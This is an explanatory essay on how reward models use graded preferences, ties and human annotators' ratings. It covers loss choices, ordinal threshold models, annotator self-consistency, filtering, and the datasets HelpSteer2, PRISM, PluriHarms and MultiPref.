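Their experiment sampled labels from a strong reward model's preference probabilities, so the labels met the assumption by construction. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and tested it on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Accuracy was 76.7% with binary labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. Most of the gain came from adding a tie option, and a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters showed the same pattern. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the Llama model gained only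 about half a percentage point.

Real annotators may not meet the assumption, because how much better a response is differs from how many people prefer it. Nearly everyone prefers a response with a misspelling corrected, so under the 75% guideline annotators should give it the strongest label. Labels that follow the guideline therefore measure importance poorly, as choice frequencies do. If annotators report importance instead, the labels no longer estimate agreement and the theorem doesn't apply.

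### A choice of loss is a rule for combining people

The choice of loss can change which response scores higher. Suppose 70% of annotators slightly prefer A (strength 1) and 30% strongly prefer B (strength 3). The table shows the score gap that minimizes each loss. A positive gap means A scores higher.

| Loss | Final gap | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.85 | A |
| Margin | 1.31 | A |
| Scaled | −0.25 | B |
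| Soft label, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.10 | A |
| Soft label, $\gamma = 0.5$ | −0.04 | B |
| Squared error | −0.20 | B |

If 70% of raters prefer response A with strength 1 and 30% prefer response B with strength 3, the plain loss favors A because it counts each rater equally. The scaled loss gives A a weight of $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$ and B a weight of $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$, so it favors B. Squared error uses the average strength, with preferences for B counted as negative. That average is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so squared error also favors B.

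The margin loss uses the strength ratings but still gives the majority's preferred response the higher reward, by a wider gap than the plain loss does. However strong the preference, the gradient from one label never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the 30% can contribute no more than 0.3 in total. Training widens the gap in the majority's favor until the total gradient from the 70% has fallen to the same level as the minority's. With soft labels, which response gets the higher reward depends on $\gamma$, a constant that developers usually think of as a technical setting.

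None of these rules is correct in general. The scaled loss gives the better result if the 30% noticed a dangerous dose that the others missed, but if they simply use the ends of every scale, it gives their preferences extra weight because of that habit. A developer who picks a loss for its benchmark score also picks one of these rules.

### When 1, 2 and 3 are not equal steps

The verdict of the scaled loss also depends on the numbers that stand for the labels. In the example above, B wins only if "much better" weighs more than $7/3$, or about 2.3, times as much as "slightly better". Weights of 1, 2 and 3 pass that threshold, but weights of 1, 1.5 and 2 do not. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model whose developers used 1, 3 and 10. Those weights favour B by 1.46, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 81%. (The paper calls these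 numbers margins, but they multiply the loss.)

Annotation guidelines give little reason to expect equal steps between ratings. The *HelpSteer2-Preference* guidelines reserve "slightly better" for minor differences such as formatting, and use "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't. Nothing in the guidelines indicates that the second difference is three times as large as the first. *HelpSteer2-Preference* also assumes equal steps when it averages the three most similar ratings for each pair and rounds the result.

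Equal steps between strength ratings can become unequal in the loss. One set of soft labels assigns probabilities of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 to four levels of strength. These correspond to reward gaps of 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94, so the step between the top two levels is about two and a half times as large as the step between the bottom two. The policy's odds of producing the preferred response over the other grow exponentially with the reward gap, which magnifies the difference.

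Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, avoid setting the numbers by hand. They use ordered logistic regression, a standard statistical method for survey answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree". The model learns thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$ on the scale of reward gaps, and a label means that the perceived difference fell between two of them:

$$P(\text{label } k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-\Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_k-\Delta), \qquad \text{push} = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-\Delta) + \sigma(\zeta_k-\Delta) - 1.$$

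Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. "Slightly better" then covers perceived differences from 0.5 to 1.5, and the gradient of its loss is zero at the midpoint, a gap of 1. At a gap of 5, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.96 and narrows the gap, whereas a margin loss would still widen it. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its loss is a margin loss with a learned margin of 3. The margin loss therefore models the strongest label reasonably well but the weaker ones poorly.

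This approach still depends on an arbitrary number. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training pair between the right thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same factor above 1 always lowers the loss. To keep these values from growing without limit, they add a penalty on large thresholds, which the developer has to tune. The thresholds are also the same for every prompt and measure differences in units of annotator noise, so they can't correct for an annotator who calls both a spelling fix and a corrected dose "much better".

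They trained three language models as reward models on two human-labelled datasets and scored them on two benchmarks. The version with mirrored thresholds, in which "A is much better" and "B is much better" mean equally large gaps, had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Margin, scaled and soft-label losses had the best average in four of the others. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods could be chance.

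The ordered model's clearest advantage was in predicting the strength rating itself. On 448 test pairs, its prediction was within one step of the human label 72.5% of the time. The other losses reached at most 48.7%, even with thresholds fitted to their reward gaps. The ordered model also performed well when the researchers shifted training labels by one step, because its thresholds could move to compensate.

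Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average size of a ranking error fell by 87% compared with the plain loss, from 3.8 to 0.5. Part of this fall may be a change of scale, because each model's errors are measured in its own reward units and the penalty keeps the ordered model's rewards small. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on scale, fell by 35%.

### Ties and forced choices

Strength scales need a place for pairs with no difference. The simplest tie model, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, assumes that people can't detect differences below some threshold $\alpha$:

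$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(\Delta-\alpha) - \sigma(-\Delta-\alpha).$$

This is ordered regression with three categories. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to DPO and sets $\alpha$ to about 1.1, so that two equal responses tie half the time. The loss on a clear preference is then a margin loss with the same margin for every pair. For a tie, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\alpha-\Delta) - \sigma(\alpha+\Delta)$, which always moves the gap towards zero.

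They also tried a model by Davidson, which keeps the odds of A winning against B winning at $e^{\Delta}$ however often people call a tie:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}+2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}\,P(A \succ B).$$

Here $\nu$ controls how common ties are. When A wins, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to $\Delta$ is $(e^{-\Delta}+\nu e^{-\Delta/2})\,P(A \succ B)$, and for a tie it is the same expression minus $1/2$.

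Developers often discard near-ties before running DPO, and experiments by Chen and colleagues support doing so for ordinary DPO. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They treated the best and worst versions as a clear preference and the two closest in score as a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO made the translations worse. When they added the ties using either tie model, quality matched that of ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and the policy stayed closer to the starting model. Results were similar for summarisation.

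The tie models also recognised ties better. Under the Rao–Kupper rule, a model trained with the Rao–Kupper loss identified 72% of ties in new pairs, while one trained only on clear preferences identified 33%. The automatic metric defined these ties, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles ties that people report.

Liu, Pan and colleagues consider tie models unnecessary, because a reward model doesn't need to predict ties and can already train on tied pairs with a soft label of 0.5. They also argue that a version with five levels would have too many constants to tune. Ordered regression largely avoids the second problem by learning the thresholds during training. Liu, Pan and colleagues got mixed results from soft labels for ties. With the number of training pairs fixed, replacing a quarter of them with ties raised the Gemma model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 84.9%,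 but replacing half lowered it to 82.8%. The Llama model showed no clear trend. A single tie constant may be too crude, since *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that it couldn't capture how the frequency of ties varies with the chatbots that people compare.

Many datasets avoid the issue by forcing a choice. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated what this does to the learned gap if people follow the Rao–Kupper model and pick at random whenever they see a tie. With $\theta = e^{\alpha}$, the plain loss learns

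$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The second term always shrinks the gap. If equal responses tie half the time, a true gap of 0.2 becomes 0.15, a gap of 1 becomes 0.77 and a gap of 3 becomes 2.54. Small gaps shrink by about a quarter, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.51. Random choices therefore keep the order of the responses but distort their relative strength.

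Liu, Ge and Zhu correct for this by subtracting the estimated distortion during training. On a dataset of human choices, the correction raised the accuracy of a very small DPO model from 53% to 60%. A larger model trained with it won 54% to 56% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, according to two AI judges. But the best setting implied that even responses with a gap of 3 should tie about a fifth of the time, while AI models labelled about 2% of pairs or fewer in the same dataset as ties. Either those models labelled far too few ties, or the improvement had another cause, such as the extra margin that the correction adds.

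Forced choices do more harm when annotators don't break ties at random. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* had no tie option, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences. The guidelines told them to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. Suppose annotators would call two equally good answers a tie half the time and split evenly between them otherwise. If every tie goes to the shorter answer, annotators choose it 75% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.1 between answers of the same quality. Scaling the loss would give these "slightly better" labels less influence over the rest of the model, but it wouldn't change the gap that best fits them.

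## How consistent one annotator's judgements are

Training on preference strength works only if the labels are reasonably stable. If an annotator's answers change from week to week, the labels in the training data depend on when the developer collected them. Researchers measure this inconsistency by giving the same person the same item twice. They can also ask an annotator to score both responses in a pair and choose between them, then check whether the scores match the choice.

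### Asking the same question twice

Kreutzer and colleagues showed a quarter of the items in their translation study twice, always in different batches. The student annotators' agreement with their own earlier answers averaged 0.40 out of 1 for five-point ratings and 0.51 for choices between two translations. This difference fits the common view that people compare more consistently than they score, but the students varied so much that it could easily be due to chance.

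Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked online workers to rate English words and phrases on a nine-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. They repeated 180 terms a few minutes to a few days later. Workers changed 37% of their ratings for these terms, and the average change was 1.27 points, or about 16% of the range.

Annotators are more consistent when the task is clearer. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person who relabelled news articles by topic had a self-agreement of about 0.80, and the AI model GPT-4o had 0.93. High self-agreement doesn't mean the judgements are correct, since a judge that always picked the longer of two answers would score 1.

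People can also be consistent when they rate pairs of responses. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs on a five-point scale and later rated some of them again with the responses in reverse order. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals. This is a lenient test, because ratings chosen at random would be that close 52% of the time.

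Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tried best–worst scaling, in which a worker sees four terms and picks the most positive and the most negative. Those two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons. A term's score is the share of times workers picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative. The researchers randomly split the answers in half and compared the rankings from each half. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best–worst scaling needed about 30% as many answers to reach 0.95. The advantage was much larger for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

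This test shows that the pooled rankings are repeatable, but not that any one worker would make the same picks again. Best–worst scores are also a kind of choice frequency and have the same weakness when used to measure importance.

### Similar items in PRISM and PluriHarms

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two published datasets with 100-point scales. In the first, PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses during conversations. For the second, *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was.

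Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

Both figures include differences that an annotator could justify. In PRISM, the embeddings compared the prompts, so the two responses in a pair could differ, as they did in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. Only 44 had the same prompt, response and chatbot.

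PluriHarms contains no exact repeats. Its 673 pairs of scores come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of these the two prompts differ in substance. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details the school keeps. In 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the annotator scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

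In each of the other three pairs, the two prompts make the same request in different words, so these pairs give a cleaner test. On these, 29% of annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

It seems that most people were fairly steady and a minority made very large changes. If the differences had instead followed a bell curve, with 29% exceeding 15 points, only about 3.5% would have exceeded 30. Of the losses described earlier, squared error is the most sensitive to errors this large.

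### What an inconsistent rating might mean

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 exact repeats in PRISM into four categories, ranging from no preference to a real one. They started from survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. This suggested that many had no opinion and answered anyway.

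| Category | What the rating reflects | Example from one annotator | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only the need to give an answer | A chatbot's reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or carelessness about the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
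| Genuine preference | A real view that is not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

They recommend that developers train on genuine preferences and drop or down-weight non-attitudes. For constructed preferences, they recommend caution and asking the question better, and for artefacts, fixing the task that produces them.

The categories are useful, but the counts don't show how common each one is in human feedback. The researchers selected only cases whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 44 cases exclude consistent ratings, which are the most likely to reflect genuine preferences. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which largely explains why they classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. A careless click would also produce the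 same scores as a missing opinion.

Consistent answers can also mislead. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every repeat test, even if the developer meant "kind".

A different experiment supports the idea that people hold some of these preferences weakly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page secretly swapped in the response the person had rejected. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many justified the response they had turned down. The page didn't show the two responses side by side, so the result may partly reflect poor memory or trust in the website. Wu didn't ask people to choose again, so the 91% doesn't measure how often their choices would change.

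### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority judgement of whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. The more consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. If inconsistent annotators tend to be lenient, collecting more ratings from the same mix of people won't remove that bias.

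The filter doesn't use repeated items, however. It groups prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculates for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of } a\text{'s ratings in random sets of the same size}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. Li and colleagues had an AI model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and chose the final 150 from these. An annotator who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 has a ratio of 0, and rating the mild prompts differently from the serious ones would raise it. The filter could remove careful annotators along with careless ones.

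The 18.6% also seems to combine two results. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Filtering out inconsistent annotators therefore changed 11% of verdicts. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, which is probably where the published figure comes from.

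Some verdicts would change with any random half of the annotators, especially in this dataset, because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the three middle levels of harm, where a small shift can change the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings and leave open whether filtering would improve one.

Kreutzer and colleagues filtered annotators by how consistently they judged repeated items. Keeping the eight most self-consistent of the 16 students who gave ratings raised agreement between students from 0.28 to 0.51, after adjusting for how each student used the scale. Keeping five of the 14 who made comparisons raised it from 0.24 to 0.39. These improvements are large, but they required dropping at least half of the annotators in each group.

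### When scores and choices conflict

A person can score one option higher but choose the other, even when they make both judgements carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic 1971 experiment on gambles by psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. One gamble might offer an 80% chance of $5 and another a 10% chance of $40, both worth $4 on average. People often chose the gamble with the likelier win but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. A common explanation for these preference reversals is that pricing a gamble draws attention to the amounts, while choosing between two draws more attention to the chance of winning.

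Something similar could happen with the two egg answers. An annotator who reads answer B alone may score it above the plainer answer A because it is friendly and includes a serving suggestion. Reading the answers side by side would show the annotator that the cooking times differ, and prompt them to check which is right.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for such conflicts in feedback on language models. They had 13 online workers score single responses from 1 to 7, and another 13 compare the same responses in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers pooled three people's answers for each item and converted the scores to rankings. Scores and choices agreed for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

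In about three quarters of the conflicts, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. When both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. The pairs with different winners also had smaller differences in score.

Different people did the scoring and the choosing, so the 40.6% also reflects ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues measured that disagreement separately by comparing one worker's choice with the pooled choice of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, with half credit given when only one side called a tie. Under the same rule, scores and choices agree about 63% of the time. The format may therefore add little disagreement beyond what different people would produce anyway, although pooled answers should agree more closely than a single worker's.

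Other tests in the same study also suggest that the way of asking matters. When GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks, its scores and choices conflicted on 58% of pairs. Conflicts remained even when both tasks asked for numbers, as the scores people gave to two responses side by side conflicted with scores for single responses on 58% of pairs.

The format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 responses and measured the gain in win rate against a reference model. When people compared responses, the gain was 11.2 points for a reward model trained on AI choices and 5.3 for one trained on AI scores. When people scored responses, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

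Scores and choices agree much more closely when the same people give both. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues had annotators score two responses and then choose between them. After pooling, the difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the preference. The correlation may be this high partly because annotators made their choices match the scores they had just given.

Annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators comparing two responses can notice differences too small for a five-point scale. That is plausible, but the procedure could also create preferences, because annotators had to choose and the researchers kept the three most similar answers out of three to five. If nobody saw a difference and everyone chose at random between the two "slightly better" options,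 three annotators would all agree 25% of the time. With five annotators, at least three would always agree, so keeping the three most similar answers would always produce a preference.

Willingness to pay is a price, so preference reversals are a concern there too. Whitfill and Slocum reduce the risk by showing annotators both responses and asking them to price the improvement from one to the other. They collected over 25,000 amounts from five annotators. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. The amounts are therefore partly predictable, although the first model had the advantage of learning their scale. Whitfill and Slocum did not have any annotator price the same pair twice as a quality check.

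### What averaging can remove

An annotator's score $s$ for a response can be written as

$$s = a + k\,u + d(t) + o + \varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is how good the response seems to that person. The constants $a$ and $k$ describe the person's use of the scale, $d(t)$ is drift over time, $o$ is the effect of order or wording, and $\varepsilon$ is random error.

| Source | Does averaging remove it? | What else helps |
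|---|---|---|
| Random error | Yes, if errors average to zero | More ratings |
| Drift | Only if each item comes up at different times | Shuffling the items for each person |
| Order and wording | Only if these vary between ratings | Reversing the order for half the ratings |
| Personal use of the scale | Not by repeating the same person | Giving everyone the same items, or standardising each person's scores |

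Averaging four ratings halves the random error, and averaging 100 cuts it to a tenth. In PluriHarms, 22% of annotators gave two versions of a question about finding flaws in software scores more than 30 points apart, but the individual changes cancelled out and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For the two requests about the reactor, 24% gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More annotators wouldn't close that gap, because the wording shifted their scores in the same direction.

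Drift is harder to identify. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) points out that people may reinterpret part of a scale after seeing more examples. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study, workers changed their answers more often as the time between ratings grew. Reinterpretation could explain this, but so could forgetting, since workers who see a word again after five minutes can remember their first answer and repeat it.

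Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, which may reflect an order effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Showing each pair in both orders would distinguish the two explanations.

When one person scores both responses, subtracting the scores partly removes the effect of how that person uses the scale. The constant $a$ drops out, but the factor $k$ remains, so a person who uses the whole scale will seem to have stronger preferences than one who stays near the middle.

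Random error affects binary choices differently. If people pick the wrong response by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, the share who choose A changes from $p$ to

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

Suppose 95% of people prefer A, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.9. With a 16% error rate, only 80% choose A and the gap falls to 1.4. Collecting more choices gives a more precise estimate of this smaller gap, not the true one. Errors in scores can cancel out, as they can in payments, but they do so less near the ends of a scale, because any error in scoring a response that deserves the maximum of 100 lowers its score.

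Wu measured this loss by swapping labels at random before training reward models. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the average reward gap in a small model, and swapping about 33% halved it in a larger one. The small model's accuracy at picking the preferred response stayed above 61% even with 30% of labels swapped, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss most of the drop in the reward gap.

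Wu also found that swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more harm than swapping the 30% with the largest. This counts in favour of the scaled loss if people make most of their errors on close pairs.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking an annotator's consistency by looking for cycles, in which the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This check needs no repeated items, and it can reveal people who switch criteria, for example by judging two pairs on grammar and the third on fluency. A person choosing at random avoids a cycle in 75% of sets of three items, so the check needs many sets.

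Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. A 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend at least 15–20 repeats per person. If an annotator changes 30% of their answers, an estimate of that rate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. This is precise enough to spot someone answering at random, but not to rank the other annotators.

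## Disagreement between annotators

Two annotators can each be consistent and still disagree. One may always prefer short answers and the other long ones, and both would pass every repeat test. A developer who collects several judgements of the same pair has to decide whether to remove the differences as mistakes or keep them as information.

### How often people differ

MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 response pairs, is useful for studying disagreement because each pair has four judgements. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two came from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Annotators could call a tie or mark a slight or clear preference.

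Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, counted a pair as divided if annotators differed over which response was better and at least one had a strong preference. This definition covered 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

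A modest error rate could produce a similar share of divided pairs. Suppose four annotators share the same preference and each clicks the wrong response 10% of the time. They will disagree on 34% of pairs. With a fifth, equally careful annotator, the figure rises to 41%.

The rate of disagreement also depends on what counts as a difference. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. About three people rated each response on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. This figure counts a 4 and a 5 as a disagreement, and three people choosing at random would differ 96% of the time.

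### What filtering does to measured agreement

Weighted kappa avoids both problems by comparing the size of the differences with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between two ratings of the same pair}}{\text{average squared difference between randomly matched ratings}}$$

A value of 1 on the agreement statistic means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. On a scale from −3 ("A is much better") to 3 ("B is much better"), a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1. The statistic doesn't distinguish disagreement about which response is better from disagreement about how much better it is. Ratings of −1 and 1 slightly favor opposite responses, while ratings of 1 and 3 both favor B, but the two pairs count equally because each is two points apart.

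In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 on the raw strength ratings. They then kept the three closest ratings for each task and dropped the 10% of tasks where those three still differed by more than two points. For example, a task rated −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because its three closest ratings, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. These steps raised kappa to 0.843. They then dropped the 22% of remaining tasks whose average rating rounded to zero, such as one rated −1, −1 and 1, which raised kappa to 0.878.

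This kind of filtering would produce high agreement even if annotators chose at random. With three random ratings per task, dropping tasks with widely spread ratings would leave 28% of tasks, and kappa on those would be about 0.8. With five ratings per task, the rule would drop nothing, because at least three ratings always fall on the same side of the scale, within two points of each other. The raw score of 0.489 is therefore a better measure of how much these annotators agreed.

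The two rules together removed about 30% of tasks. Wang and colleagues had a reasonable motive, since a near-zero average is little guide to which response to reward. But the discarded tasks include those on which people really disagree, and users will still ask the model similar questions.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) followed almost the same procedure in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with more than 6,400 annotators, and reported a kappa of 0.890. They excluded tasks with a wide spread of ratings, which they interpreted as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important.

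Their data also suggest that strength ratings depend on which company recruits the annotators. One company's annotators worked on general, science and coding tasks, and their pooled ratings clustered around "better" in each direction. Another company's annotators worked on tasks in languages other than English, and their ratings clustered around zero. The researchers suspect that the companies trained people differently, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. If training is the cause, a scaled loss would give less weight to the multilingual tasks for no good reason.

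### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of pairs on which annotators disagreed and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Pretending to be a database server by describing it or by showing a command line | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Advice on a gold or silver necklace in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
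| Format | Comparing two styles of hot pot in numbered lists or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two nonsense poems that give a recipe for beans | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Schrödinger's cat explained with more or less physics | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | Whether to discuss physical discipline for pets | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for inability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
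| Complying or refusing | Designing a game about overthrowing the government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Different replies to a question with a prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A false claim or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One study attributes most disagreement to individual preferences, because factors such as length, technical level and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed. But these factors describe how the responses differ, which may not be why the annotators disagreed. If two careless annotators choose at random between a long answer and a short one, and happen to choose differently, they will appear to disagree about length. A fairer test would also count how often responses differ in length when annotators agree.

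The study gives firmer evidence about how reward models score pairs that divide annotators. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict HelpSteer2's pooled scores. The model scored one response 1.57 points above the other when annotators agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points above when they strongly preferred opposite responses. The difference was 0.86 points for pairs that most annotators called a tie. A policy trained on these scores would learn disputed preferences almost as strongly as shared ones.

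Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't solve this. On MultiPref, it lowered the average predicted probability for agreed preferences from 79% to 67%, but it also lowered the figure for agreed ties, from 66% to 58%. The model became less confident overall without learning which pairs annotators disagree on. Given one strongly divided pair and one agreed pair, a useful reward model would usually give the divided pair the smaller reward gap. Every standard model in the study did so slightly less than half the time.

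AI judges also tend to pick a winner when annotators disagree. On MultiPref, one judge named a winner for 74% of divided pairs, about as often as for agreed ones (73%). When annotators were divided over whether the model should comply or refuse, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time. Benchmarks that rely on such judges can therefore penalise a developer who has chosen a cautious policy.

### Estimates of label noise

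Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so researchers have to estimate label errors indirectly. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a classifier trained on other examples confidently predicts a different label.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
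| SHP | People | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | AI model | 6.09% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI models | 1.44% |

In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early collection of human comparisons, 39% of labels were flagged because they conflicted with a classifier's output. This isn't the annotators' error rate, because the classifier may be mistaken. It may also have learned the majority's preferences and flagged labels from annotators who don't share them.

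The way Pan and colleagues set up the task may also have inflated the figure. They study reward models that judge one response at a time, and their count of 321,600 examples is twice the number of pairs in HH-RLHF's training set. If they classified each response separately as preferred or rejected, the classifier had no access to the other response in the pair, so a good answer rejected in favour of an excellent one would look like a labelling error. This would help to explain why the two highest figures come from datasets of comparisons, while the other three datasets contain ratings of single responses.

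### Error or genuine difference

One reason to treat disagreement as error is that some questions have a right answer. An annotator who knows that twelve minutes gives a hard yolk is correct even if three others preferred the friendlier recipe. Another reason is that annotators differ in knowledge and care. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, therefore assume that each pair of responses has one true preference, which annotators report with varying accuracy. They add that this true preference is a statistical summary of the labels and needn't be the only correct answer.

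The opposing case starts with questions that have several good answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, and the larger federation, including Sabah and Sarawak, dates from 1963. Two people could give different answers without either being wrong, and a reward model that learned only one date would be worse than one that rewarded an explanation of both.

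Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three responses and three judges, who could accept as many responses as they liked. On 79% of prompts, two or more responses each received a majority of acceptable votes. They conclude that naming a single winner discards valid answers.

The 79% is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting that share at random would have given two or more responses a majority on about 80% of prompts. Many participants also accepted several responses to the same prompt, which is closer to a tie than a disagreement. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, the winning response gave practical advice, but a majority also accepted one that weighed moral principle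 against career obligations.

Ali and colleagues found that some disagreement depends on who is rating. The odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black than for White participants. Purely random mistakes wouldn't produce these differences between groups. But agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale like kappa's, so people in the same group also disagreed a great deal.

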